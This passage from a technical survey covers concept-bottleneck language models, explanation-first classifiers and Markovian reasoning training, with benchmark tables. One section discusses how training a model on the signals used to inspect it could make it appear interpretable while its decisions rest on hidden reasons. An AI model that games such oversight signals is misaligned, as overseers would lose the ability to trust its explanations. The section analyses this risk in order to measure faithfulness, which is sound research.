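Without either objective, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint objective alone, correcting them all lowered it by 0.0019. The remaining harm from correcting only some concepts is small, and a correction order counts as harmful even if the loss rises only slightly above its starting value at one of many steps. Still, in about half of the orders, correct information made the model worse at some point. Harm was also greater when the concept list left more of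 the answer unexplained, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary. The tests used random orders and accurate corrections, so they don't show how often a real expert, who chooses which concepts to check and sometimes makes mistakes, would run into the problem.

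## Concept layers in large language models: CB-LLM and Steerling-8B

A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, and 112 attributes are nearly enough for that. A language model chooses each word or word piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and the choice depends on topic, grammar, tone and everything written so far. No list of named concepts covers all of this, so a concept layer for text generation needs an extra path for whatever the list leaves out. The named concepts explain less of the model's output when it depends more on that path.

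### Concept scores for whole texts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, started with classification. Their method, CB-LLM, turns an existing language model into a concept bottleneck model without human concept labels. They asked ChatGPT once per class for typical concepts, which gave 208 concepts for film-review sentences and 476 for DBpedia, a collection of texts in 14 categories. A small model *E* that turns text into a list of numbers then scored every concept *c* against every text *x*:

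score = *E*(*c*) · *E*(*x*)

The product is high when the concept and the text have similar meanings. For DBpedia, asking a language model about each concept-text pair would have taken more than 266 million queries, while this method took about 1.6 hours.

Some scores are wrong because a text can be similar in meaning to a concept without containing it. Sun and colleagues correct the scores using each text's correct class. ChatGPT generated each concept for a particular class, so they set a concept's score to zero if it is negative or if the text belongs to a different class. They then train the language model and the concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores, and a linear layer to classify the text from them. The table shows accuracy in percent with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the underlying model.

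| Model | Film sentences | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Black box | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

The correction closes nearly all of the accuracy gap, but only by including each review's verdict in its concept labels. The book-holder review is positive but calls the product "a bit expensive for plastic". If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, the correction sets its score to zero for this review, although the buyer complains about the price. The label now means "overpriced, in a negative review", so there is leakage before training begins.

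Crowd workers rated how well each concept's highest-scoring texts fitted its name, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5. A baseline that used Llama 3 to label 1,000 texts per dataset got 2.75. These ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility, though Sun and colleagues call them a measure of faithfulness. Workers saw only the top texts, so they could not notice, for example, complaints about price that had a score of zero.

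An intervention gives better evidence. When the researchers switched off the concept "overpriced", the model's classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about overpricing. The concept therefore affected decisions, mostly on reviews where one would expect it to.

### Neurons without names

For generation, Sun and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and took each dataset's classes as the concepts. The news model had only four: world, sport, business and technology. Beside the concept layer they placed unsupervised neurons, which have no assigned meaning, and the final layer computes each possible next word's score from both:

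word's score = Σ (concept score × its weight for the word) + Σ (unsupervised neuron × its weight for the word)

The sport score can help explain why the model produced "striker" rather than "shares", but not why it produced "striker" rather than "goalkeeper". That choice has to come from the unsupervised neurons, as does nearly all of the grammar. These neurons can also learn to detect sport themselves, in which case the sport score would be accurate but would hardly affect the text.

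To prevent this, the researchers train a linear classifier to predict the topic from the unsupervised neurons, and train those neurons to make the classifier's prediction useless. If *p* is the probability the classifier gives each topic, the neurons' loss is:

Σ *p* log *p*

This is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when it gives each of four topics 25%, so lowering the loss pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all topics. The approach resembles the complement predictor, which looked for evidence in the words that a selector left out. The approach removes only information about the listed concepts that a linear classifier can find.

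To test the result, Sun and colleagues set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and had a classifier check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They measured fluency by perplexity, using the original Llama 3 to score the text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the scoring model would be choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

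| | Film sentences | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success, CB-LLM | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success, no adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity, CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, no adversarial training | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned black box | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training clearly makes the concepts more powerful, but the loss of fluency is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues regard the perplexities as similar because text that is not fluent can quickly reach about 500. This comparison rules out gibberish, but on Yelp the perplexity is twice the black box's, and on film sentences the adversarial training itself nearly doubled it.

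Steering also uses extreme settings. Setting the sport score to 100 can force the model to write about sport even if scores in the usual range contribute little to its ordinary output.

### Three paths to each word in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts, and its concept layer was part of the model from the start of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words and can write several words of a block at once. The concept layer also works in models that write from left to right.

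The concept names come from a pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the developers grouped about 14 million distinct tags into concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training data, about 11 billion passages. These labels record whether a concept occurs in a passage but not at which word. Steerling gives each word position its own concept score *k* and combines them:

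probability that the concept occurs = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)(1 − *k*₃)…

For three words with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this gives 0.78. Reversing the scores also gives 0.78, so the model can't learn from the label which word expresses the concept.

Steerling also has 101,196 discovered concepts, which it learns without labels and which get names, if at all, only after training. Each concept, known or discovered, has a direction, a list of numbers that the model multiplies by the concept's score. The sum of these products goes to the final layer, together with a residual that contains whatever the concepts missed:

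state passed on = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The final layer is linear, so each word's score splits into the same three parts. Suppose the model is about to write "risk" in a warning against putting all one's savings into a single stock. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the known concept "Risk and Danger" has a score of 0.8 and its direction adds 2.5 to the word's score per unit, so it contributes 2.0. Other known concepts add 1.0, discovered concepts 3.5 and the residual 0.9, for a total of 7.4. Setting "Risk and Danger" to zero with everything else fixed lowers the total to exactly 5.4. After the last stage of training, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active for any word, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

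The program computes the residual by subtracting the two concept sums from the network's internal state, so the three parts always add up to the original state, as the June 2026 version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes. If the program recalculated the residual after the edit above, the total would return to 7.4. In ordinary use, the final layer receives everything the network computed, so there is no exclusion guarantee and, strictly speaking, no bottleneck.

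*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the original design, in which every prediction had to go through known or discovered concepts, with no residual path around them. But in a later test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the residual reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, from about 36% to 31%. The developers kept the residual but blanked it out at random during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, to reduce the model's reliance on it.

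### The share that passes through concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a word's score as:

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

For the finished model, the average is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gave a figure of over 84% and reported that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model does not rely mainly on the residual.

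The average is much weaker evidence about the known concepts. The formula counts known and discovered concepts together, so the average would be the same if nearly all of their contribution came from the discovered ones. In the invented example, the two kinds together supply 6.5/7.4, or 88%, but the known concepts alone supply only 41%.

The concept share can also be misleading because it uses absolute values. If known concepts add 5 to a word's score, discovered concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the residual. A concept that adds the same amount to every word's score also raises the share without affecting which word the model chooses.

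The discovered concepts are also somewhat harder to interpret. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports coherence scores centred around 0.20–0.30 for discovered concepts and 0.35–0.45 for known ones, with considerable overlap. These scores combine how distinct, concentrated and coherent a concept is in the model's internal numbers.

### Benchmarks and training compute

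The developers trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion words and word pieces, using about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The main run took about 21 days on 320 A100 chips. The June version compares Steerling with six open models that, by the developers' estimate, used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The comparison uses the average score on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

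| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling scores about six points below the average of the other six models, which is respectable given its smaller budget. But those models date from 2023 to early 2025, and they also differ from Steerling in data and training, so the comparison does not show how much the concept layer lowers the score. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, scores ten points higher than Steerling but used more compute. Some of Steerling's weaknesses had causes other than the concept layer. Its developers attribute a fall in its MMLU score late in the main run to masking too many words, and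 training on a further 150 billion words and word pieces repaired much of the damage.

The better evidence on overhead comes from pairs of small models, one with the concept layer and one without. The developers conclude from these pairs that the layer adds a small overhead that does not grow with scale. The layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter core but only about 4% of Steerling's, which is a good reason to expect the relative overhead to shrink as models grow.

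However, the small concept models cover only about a 30-fold range of compute, and Steerling used almost 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The best forecast from the small models was a loss of 2.61, which is much closer to Steerling's actual loss of 2.72 than the 2.25 from a simple straight-line forecast. Steerling still did worse than the best forecast, with a perplexity about 12% higher.

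### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves as models grow. In the small models, four measures improved with more compute: how well concept scores matched their labels, how much of each word's score came from concepts, how well each concept's direction matched its name, and how independent known and discovered concepts were of each other. A language model rated the match with names from 1 to 5, based on the words each direction favours most. The table compares Steerling with two forecasts from the small models, one based on total compute and the other on model size and amount of data separately. For dependence between known and discovered concepts, lower is better.

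| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match with names | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Dependence | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The developers emphasise that Steerling's concepts were more independent than the compute-based forecast predicted. But their dependence was about two and a half times as high as predicted by the other forecast, which the August version added. That forecast fitted the small models better, explaining 94% of the variation in dependence, compared with 75% for compute alone. The trend among small models is encouraging, but it doesn't establish what happens at Steerling's size.

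The measures also did not improve steadily during Steerling's training. The match with names peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run, and dependence rose sharply in the last third. More fundamentally, all four measures could improve while the named concepts' share of each word's score fell, because none of them tracks that share separately.

### Training a model to look interpretable

In *simulus shortform*, the LessWrong user simulus objected that training Steerling to align its concept scores with labels could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. simulus calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname in AI safety for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training could teach the model to produce the right signals while basing its decisions on something those signals don't show.

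The exact decomposition addresses the causal part of this objection, because Steerling's concept scores are terms in the sum that produces each word. Scores that were only computed alongside a model could match every label without affecting its output.

But as with the self-explaining networks, an exact sum is not enough, since any black-box model's internal state can also be written as a sum of arbitrary directions plus a residual. The explanation also depends on whether the concept names are correct, which can't be determined from the sum.

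Steerling's developers accept this distinction. The June version gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, so its reported contribution is correct but its name is incomplete. To limit such leakage, the developers often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training. In a small test, when they phased out this replacement entirely, the match between the concepts' directions and their names stayed near 2.6 out of 5. When they kept it half the time, the match was about 3.7, with the same language performance. Training scores to match labels was therefore not enough to keep the directions close to the names. In Steerling itself, they phased out the replacement only in the last stage, and the match held at 3.77.

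Some of the evidence for the names is weak because training targets it directly. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, but the concept loss rewards matching those labels. The match between directions and names is more independent evidence, since nothing in the main training run directly required a concept's direction to favour words related to its name. A rating of 3.73 at the end of that run suggests that most directions are related to their labels, though it doesn't rule out additional, hidden content.

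Even a correctly named concept may not be the reason the model produced a word. The labels describe whole passages, including the masked words the model has to predict, so a high score for "Risk and Danger" partly means that a word like "risk" is likely to come next. The network's 32 layers may have selected "risk" for some other reason and then produced a matching concept score. The concept would then contribute to the word's score but only reflect a choice already made, much like the highlight from a dominant selector. The developers explicitly don't claim that the entire model is understandable.

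Reasons that nobody labelled can also pass through the discovered concepts or the residual. Training penalises only linear correlation between these parts and the known concepts, and it does not penalise these parts for carrying information that the known concepts don't cover.

Steering, which turns up a concept to change the text accordingly, does not fully answer these doubts. In a test on 72 concepts after the main run, a language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, even though their directions were part of the model.

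The developers then added training phases in which they injected concept directions and rewarded the model for responding. The steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. This training makes Steerling easier to control, but it also makes steering weaker evidence about the model's explanations. A model can learn to write about risk when someone injects the "Risk and Danger" direction, even if that concept did not drive its earlier, unsteered text.

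There is still little outside evidence of faithfulness. The weights are public, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, but it does not test faithfulness. A more useful test would take passages with identical concept labels and check whether the "sports" score still predicts the gender of the people described.

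## Writing an explanation first and classifying from it alone: e-SNLI and NILE

An explainer that writes sentences can use concepts nobody thought to name in advance, unlike one limited to a list of named concepts. Researchers have studied this design mostly on the task of judging how two sentences relate.

### Does one sentence follow from another?

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. Suppose the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck. "A man is touching a truck" follows from it, so the label is *entailment*. "A man is asleep in bed" cannot be true of the same scene, so the label is *contradiction*. "A man is repairing his truck" may or may not be true, so the label is *neutral*. The SNLI dataset, from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), contains about 570,000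 such pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

Highlights explain these decisions poorly. If a selector picks out "woman" and "person", a reader can't tell whether the model has learned that every woman is a person or that every person is a woman. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) therefore collected a written explanation for every pair. One premise describes a child on a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis calls them mother and daughter. The explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

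Another hope behind e-SNLI was that explanations would be harder than labels to get right by a shortcut. Workers often used words like "nobody" when writing contradictions, so a model that receives only the hypothesis can guess the label correctly about two-thirds of the time. On the first 100 test pairs, such a model got 66 labels right but wrote correct explanations for fewer than seven.

### Explaining after the label or before it

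Camburu and colleagues built a label-first model, which classifies the pair and then writes an explanation for its label. They also built an explanation-first model, in which an explainer writes a sentence about the pair without receiving a label, and a separately trained predictor classifies from that sentence alone. They graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, with partial credit, and reported the share of correct explanations among the pairs that the model had labeled correctly.

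| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Classifying from the explanation alone lowered label accuracy by a little over two percentage points. The models that explained first wrote better explanations, but it is unclear whether the order was the reason, because the researchers tuned these models for explanations alone and the label-first model for label accuracy. About half of the improvement came from attention, which gives the explainer access to individual words.

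Camburu and colleagues concluded that when the explanation-first model gives the right label, it is more likely to do so for the right reasons. That is true only if the predictor uses the reasoning in the explanation.

### Wording that gives away the label

The predictor found the right label 96.8% of the time when given only an explanation written by a person. That accuracy is suspiciously high, because the same explanation can support different labels. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

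However, people tend to phrase their explanations differently for each label. They write "just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs, "… implies …" for entailment and "one cannot … and … simultaneously" for contradiction. A predictor can learn to classify from these patterns alone. Camburu and colleagues replaced the most formulaic explanations, about 11% of them all, but milder patterns remained.

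The patterns also cast doubt on the explainer, which must have already inferred "neutral" to write "just because … doesn't mean …". Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that the explainer therefore infers the label first and conveys it through the form of the sentence, which makes the explanation much like one written after the decision. The explainer is the written counterpart of the dominant selector. The exclusion guarantee holds because the predictor never receives the original pair, but the explainer has already chosen the label.

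As support, they cite contradictions that Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) found in the explanation-first model in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. Camburu's team reversed the explanations the model wrote for the test set, either by deleting "not" or by swapping one label's pattern for another's. At least one of these methods applied to all but 2.6% of the test set. A second network then wrote a new hypothesis intended to make the model produce the reversed explanation.

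In one case, the premise describes a guy snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside and predicted "entailment". For "The guy is outside", it generated the explanation that snowboarding is *not* done outside and predicted "contradiction". The search found 540 distinct pairs of conflicting explanations. The researchers estimated that about 443 of these came from realistic hypotheses, equivalent to 4.5% of the test set.

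An explainer would make this kind of mistake if it picked a label and then filled in the matching pattern, but also if it had learned too little about snowboarding. The contradictions are therefore consistent with Kumar and Talukdar's argument but don't prove it.

### One candidate explanation for each label

In Kumar and Talukdar's own system, NILE, the explainers do not choose the label. NILE has three explainers, each a copy of the language model GPT-2 trained on the explanations for one label. For every pair, each explainer generates an explanation supporting its own label, whether or not that label is right. A predictor based on RoBERTa scores the three candidates, and NILE uses the highest-scoring one as its explanation.

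In one example, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch a plane's propeller, and the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball. The entailment explainer generated "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction explainer generated the explanation that a child can't touch a propeller while playing with a ball, and the neutral explainer generated the explanation that reaching up doesn't mean the child is playing with one. Every input now contains all three patterns, so the patterns alone no longer reveal the answer. The predictor has to detect, for instance, that a propeller is not a ball.

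The predictor in the strict version of NILE receives only the three explanations, while the predictor in the main version also receives the original pair. The table compares the best strict version and one main version with a rebuilt copy of the 2018 model and with a black-box classifier that chooses a label first and then picks the matching candidate explanation. All four were trained on SNLI. MultiNLI contains similar pairs from many kinds of writing and speech. The explanation scores are the number of explanations judged correct out of 100, averaged over several annotators.

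| Model | SNLI labels | SNLI explanations | MultiNLI labels | MultiNLI explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 design, one explanation | 86.2% | 71.2 | 56.1% | 22.7 |
| NILE, explanations only | 88.1% | 78.0 | 61.3% | 43.3 |
| NILE, explanations and pair | 90.9% | 81.4 | 72.9% | 45.7 |
| Black box, explanation picked afterwards | 91.5% | 81.4 | 79.3% | 47.7 |

The exclusion guarantee lowers accuracy by about three percentage points on familiar text and 18 on unfamiliar text, where the explainers write much worse sentences. The black box gives at least as many correct explanations as NILE, even though its explanations play no part in its decisions. Counting correct explanations therefore can't show which system is more faithful.

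### Explanations borrowed from other pairs

The main version brings back the problem of form. A predictor that receives the pair together with one candidate can use the candidate's pattern as a cue for which label to check. Given an "implies" sentence, it can check the pair for entailment without evaluating the sentence itself. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added mismatched examples to the training data. For an entailment pair, the predictor was trained to score the pair's own entailment explanation above those taken from other pairs.

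They tested the result by giving each test pair a random set of explanations of the same form from other pairs. A predictor that relies on the explanations' content should fail this test. For models trained without the mismatched examples, accuracy fell only from about 92% to 88–90%, so they classified almost as well with unrelated explanations. For models trained with the mismatched examples, accuracy fell to 32–35%, about chance level.

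The standard sufficiency test, which erases the pair and keeps only the explanations, would have ranked the wrong models higher. Models without the extra training still reached 69 to 75% accuracy on it, compared with 41 to 46% for those with it. Another variant received the pair and all three explanations as one long text. Erasing the explanations lowered its accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.2%, so its accuracy hardly depended on them.

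The repaired model was trained to handle the same kind of mismatch that the test uses, and it could pass without following the reasoning. It might check whether an explanation mentions the same things as the sentence pair, then go back to using the pattern as an instruction. A stricter test would keep the topic and the pattern but make the reasoning wrong, for example by changing "two young children are two kids" to "two young children are two adults". Kumar and Talukdar accept that other shortcuts may remain, and see NILE's main advantage as making such tests possible.

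### Measuring help without rewarding giveaways

Explanations that give away the answer also distort simulatability tests. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model can tell the answer from the human explanation alone for about 97% of e-SNLI pairs and 85% of the questions in CoS-E, a dataset of everyday questions with written explanations. A good reason often makes the answer obvious, so they don't consider this a fault in the explanations, but a test should not give full credit for restating the answer.

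Their measure splits the explanations into those that reveal the model's answer and those that don't. Within each group, it calculates how much the explanations improve an observer's accuracy in predicting that answer, then averages the two gains with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten lower it by 10. The average gain across all 100 is 26 points, but the adjusted score is 10.

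The best model by this measure, much like NILE, wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, and its explanations scored nearly as high as people's. In general, explanations written for a given answer scored higher than those written from the question alone. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) pursues the same aim by measuring what an explanation adds beyond clues that a small model can exploit.

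### Tasks that fit the pipeline poorly

e-SNLI is a favourable case for classifying from the explanation alone, because the annotators had instructions to write sentences that make sense by themselves. Wiegreffe and colleagues, whose hamburger question showed what can go wrong when the predictor doesn't receive the question, found that giving the predictor the original pair as well as a human explanation raised accuracy on e-SNLI by only one point. The table shows the label accuracy of their models, all built from T5, a language model from Google.

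| Model | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.0% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Answer and explanation from one model | 90.8% | 64.8% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, answer from it alone | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |

The loss on the everyday questions comes mostly from bad explanations. With three answer choices and no question, the predictor was right 84.8% of the time when it received human explanations and 53.5% when it received the explainer's. The explainer had fewer than 8,000 training examples, compared with about 549,000 for e-SNLI, and almost every question has different answer choices. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that an explainer has to work out the answer before it can justify it, but this one was never given the answer in training.

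They also found that the same predictor did better with explanations from the joint model, which writes its answer first. Some of that advantage may come from explanations that give away the answer. For the hamburger question, the joint model answered "have fun" and explained that having fun is the only thing people are trying to do.

### Two tests of jointly trained models

A joint model offers no exclusion guarantee, so Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for evidence that its answer and explanation are at least connected. Their robustness test added increasing random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. If the answer broke down while the explanation stayed sensible, or the reverse, the two would be unlikely to share a cause. On the three-choice questions, both remained stable up to a noise level of 15 and broke down at around 20.

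The other test checks whether the same words matter for both the answer and the explanation. The researchers used gradients to find the words most important for the answer, removed the top 10 to 30% and retrained the model. This made the explanations worse than removing random words did. Removing the words most important for the explanation likewise reduced answer accuracy.

The model passed both tests on all three datasets, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tests as necessary, not sufficient, for faithfulness. The noise test seems especially easy to pass. At a noise level of 20, the model produced broken text such as "a hamburger is a hamburger", and noise that severe would probably ruin any two outputs of the same network. Finding that the same words matter to both the answer and the explanation does not prove faithfulness either, because "hamburger" and "friends" matter to anyone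 who answers the question or invents a reason for the answer.

### Do freely written explanations predict behaviour?

Current language models explain themselves far more fluently, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, offers the best evidence that these explanations are worth something. The researchers turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Each of 18 models answered and explained itself, with the order of answer and explanation varied at random. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then acted as observers. They received the question and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to a real record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is:

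gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 75% to 82%, the gain is 7 of a possible 25 percentage points, or 28%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Any capable model's plausible explanation provided around nine-tenths of this benefit, though models were consistently better at explaining themselves. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. For the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 points.

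The averages also hide serious failures. For 5 to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. The gain on moral dilemmas averaged only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

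*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models used as observers often just solve the task themselves, and that explanations change their predictions little. When the researchers hid the class names, the best-scoring "explanation" merely revealed them, which is another case of the giveaway problem. The February study is less exposed to both problems because it subtracts accuracy without the explanation and its observers already have the model's original answer.

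Its questions are also unusually tidy, with only a few features that could matter. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma 3, a model from Google, misread the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

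In *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations. A model may answer the same question differently on another run, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also keep its answer after a test deletes the relevant words, because it can rely on what it learned in training. They would rather judge an explanation by whether it helps people act well, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

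These objections apply most directly to tests that delete words, and a footnote leaves out simulatability. The February study used real records instead of artificial edits, and it measured the effect of random variation for two models. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect observer could have achieved a gain of 77.8%, but the actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that asking for an explanation can change the decision. This is a problem for anyone trying to explain a decision the model would have made anyway, but a system that answers from its explanation depends on that influence.

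## Answering from the reasoning text alone: Markovian training

A language model that reasons before answering writes its chain of thought first, as in the explanation-first design, but it still has the question when it writes the answer. Its answer therefore comes from P(answer | question, reasoning). The chain of thought would be a bottleneck only if the model answered from the reasoning alone, using P(answer | reasoning).

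Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often this makes a difference. They took chains of thought that had led Gemma 2 9B to the right answer, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, which contains harder reasoning tasks, it ended with a wrong answer in 40.9% of cases. The written steps therefore constrain the answer less when the task is easy for the model, since a wrong number in one step does little harm if the right number is still in the question.

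### Removing the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have a model read a question and write a reasoning text of limited length. They then delete the question, and the model predicts the answer from the reasoning text alone. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its current state, which here is the reasoning text. The exclusion guarantee holds for the question, as it did for the classifiers that read only an explanation of two sentences. Unlike those classifiers, Markovian training doesn't need explanations written by people, only questions and their right answers.

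The reward for a text is its gain over a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own text for the same question:

reward = ln P(right answer | trained model's text) − ln P′(right answer | frozen model's text)

P is the trained model's probability and P′ the frozen model's. If these are 0.8 and 0.05, the reward is ln(0.8/0.05) = 2.77.

In each round of training, the model writes several texts for one question. The program then removes the question and records how probable each text makes the right answer. To compare the texts, it subtracts the average reward from each text's reward and divides by the standard deviation. For example, if four texts give the right answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the frozen model's probability is 0.05, the rewards are 2.77, 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, which become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes texts like the first two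 more probable and texts like the last two less probable. The 2016 word-selection model used the same method, REINFORCE, but sampled masks instead of texts.

The frozen model's score is the same for all four texts, so subtracting the average cancels it. This score therefore has no effect on what the model learns, but it lets researchers read the reward as an improvement over the untrained model.

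The training loss has two more parts. The first directly trains the network to predict the right answer from the texts it writes, because the same network does both the writing and the predicting. The second penalizes writing that drifts from what the original model would have written, which is meant to keep the texts in ordinary language.

The effect is clearest when the task is adding fifteen numbers. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote out a running total ("1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and so on), and its accuracy rose from 1% to 98%.

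### Accuracy with and without the question

Viteri and colleagues trained a comparison model in the same way, except that the question stayed in its input while it answered. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, and SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic word problems.

| Task | Before training | Question kept | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
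| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

Viteri and colleagues put the loss at about three to four percentage points on average. Most of this loss comes from MMLU, the test of general knowledge, where it is 13.2 points. The loss averages 1.2 points on the other four tasks, and only on GSM8K is it larger than the sampling error. On GSM8K, the training recipe may matter more than the missing question, since a version that also removed the question but left out the direct adjustment of the answer prediction reached 62.2%. On MMLU, the best variant reached 62.8%, which is still about six points short.

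The matched model is a fair comparison for the effect of removing the question, but it is weak. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, got 84.6% on GSM8K from Llama 3.1 8B just by asking it to reason step by step. Replacing an ordinary chain of thought with this version would therefore lower accuracy by far more than six points. Viteri and colleagues limited the reasoning to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) on this task, which may explain much of the difference. The method also doesn't work with every model. Training raised Qwen3 4B from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0% to 0.5% on adding fifteen numbers.

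### Damaged texts

To test how much the model relies on its text, Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut off the beginning or the end, damaging between 20% and 100% of the text. On average, accuracy fell more for the model without the question than for the matched model, by 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On addition, it fell 1.5 points less. Both models needed the running totals there, and each lost about half of its right answers when a fifth of the characters were replaced.

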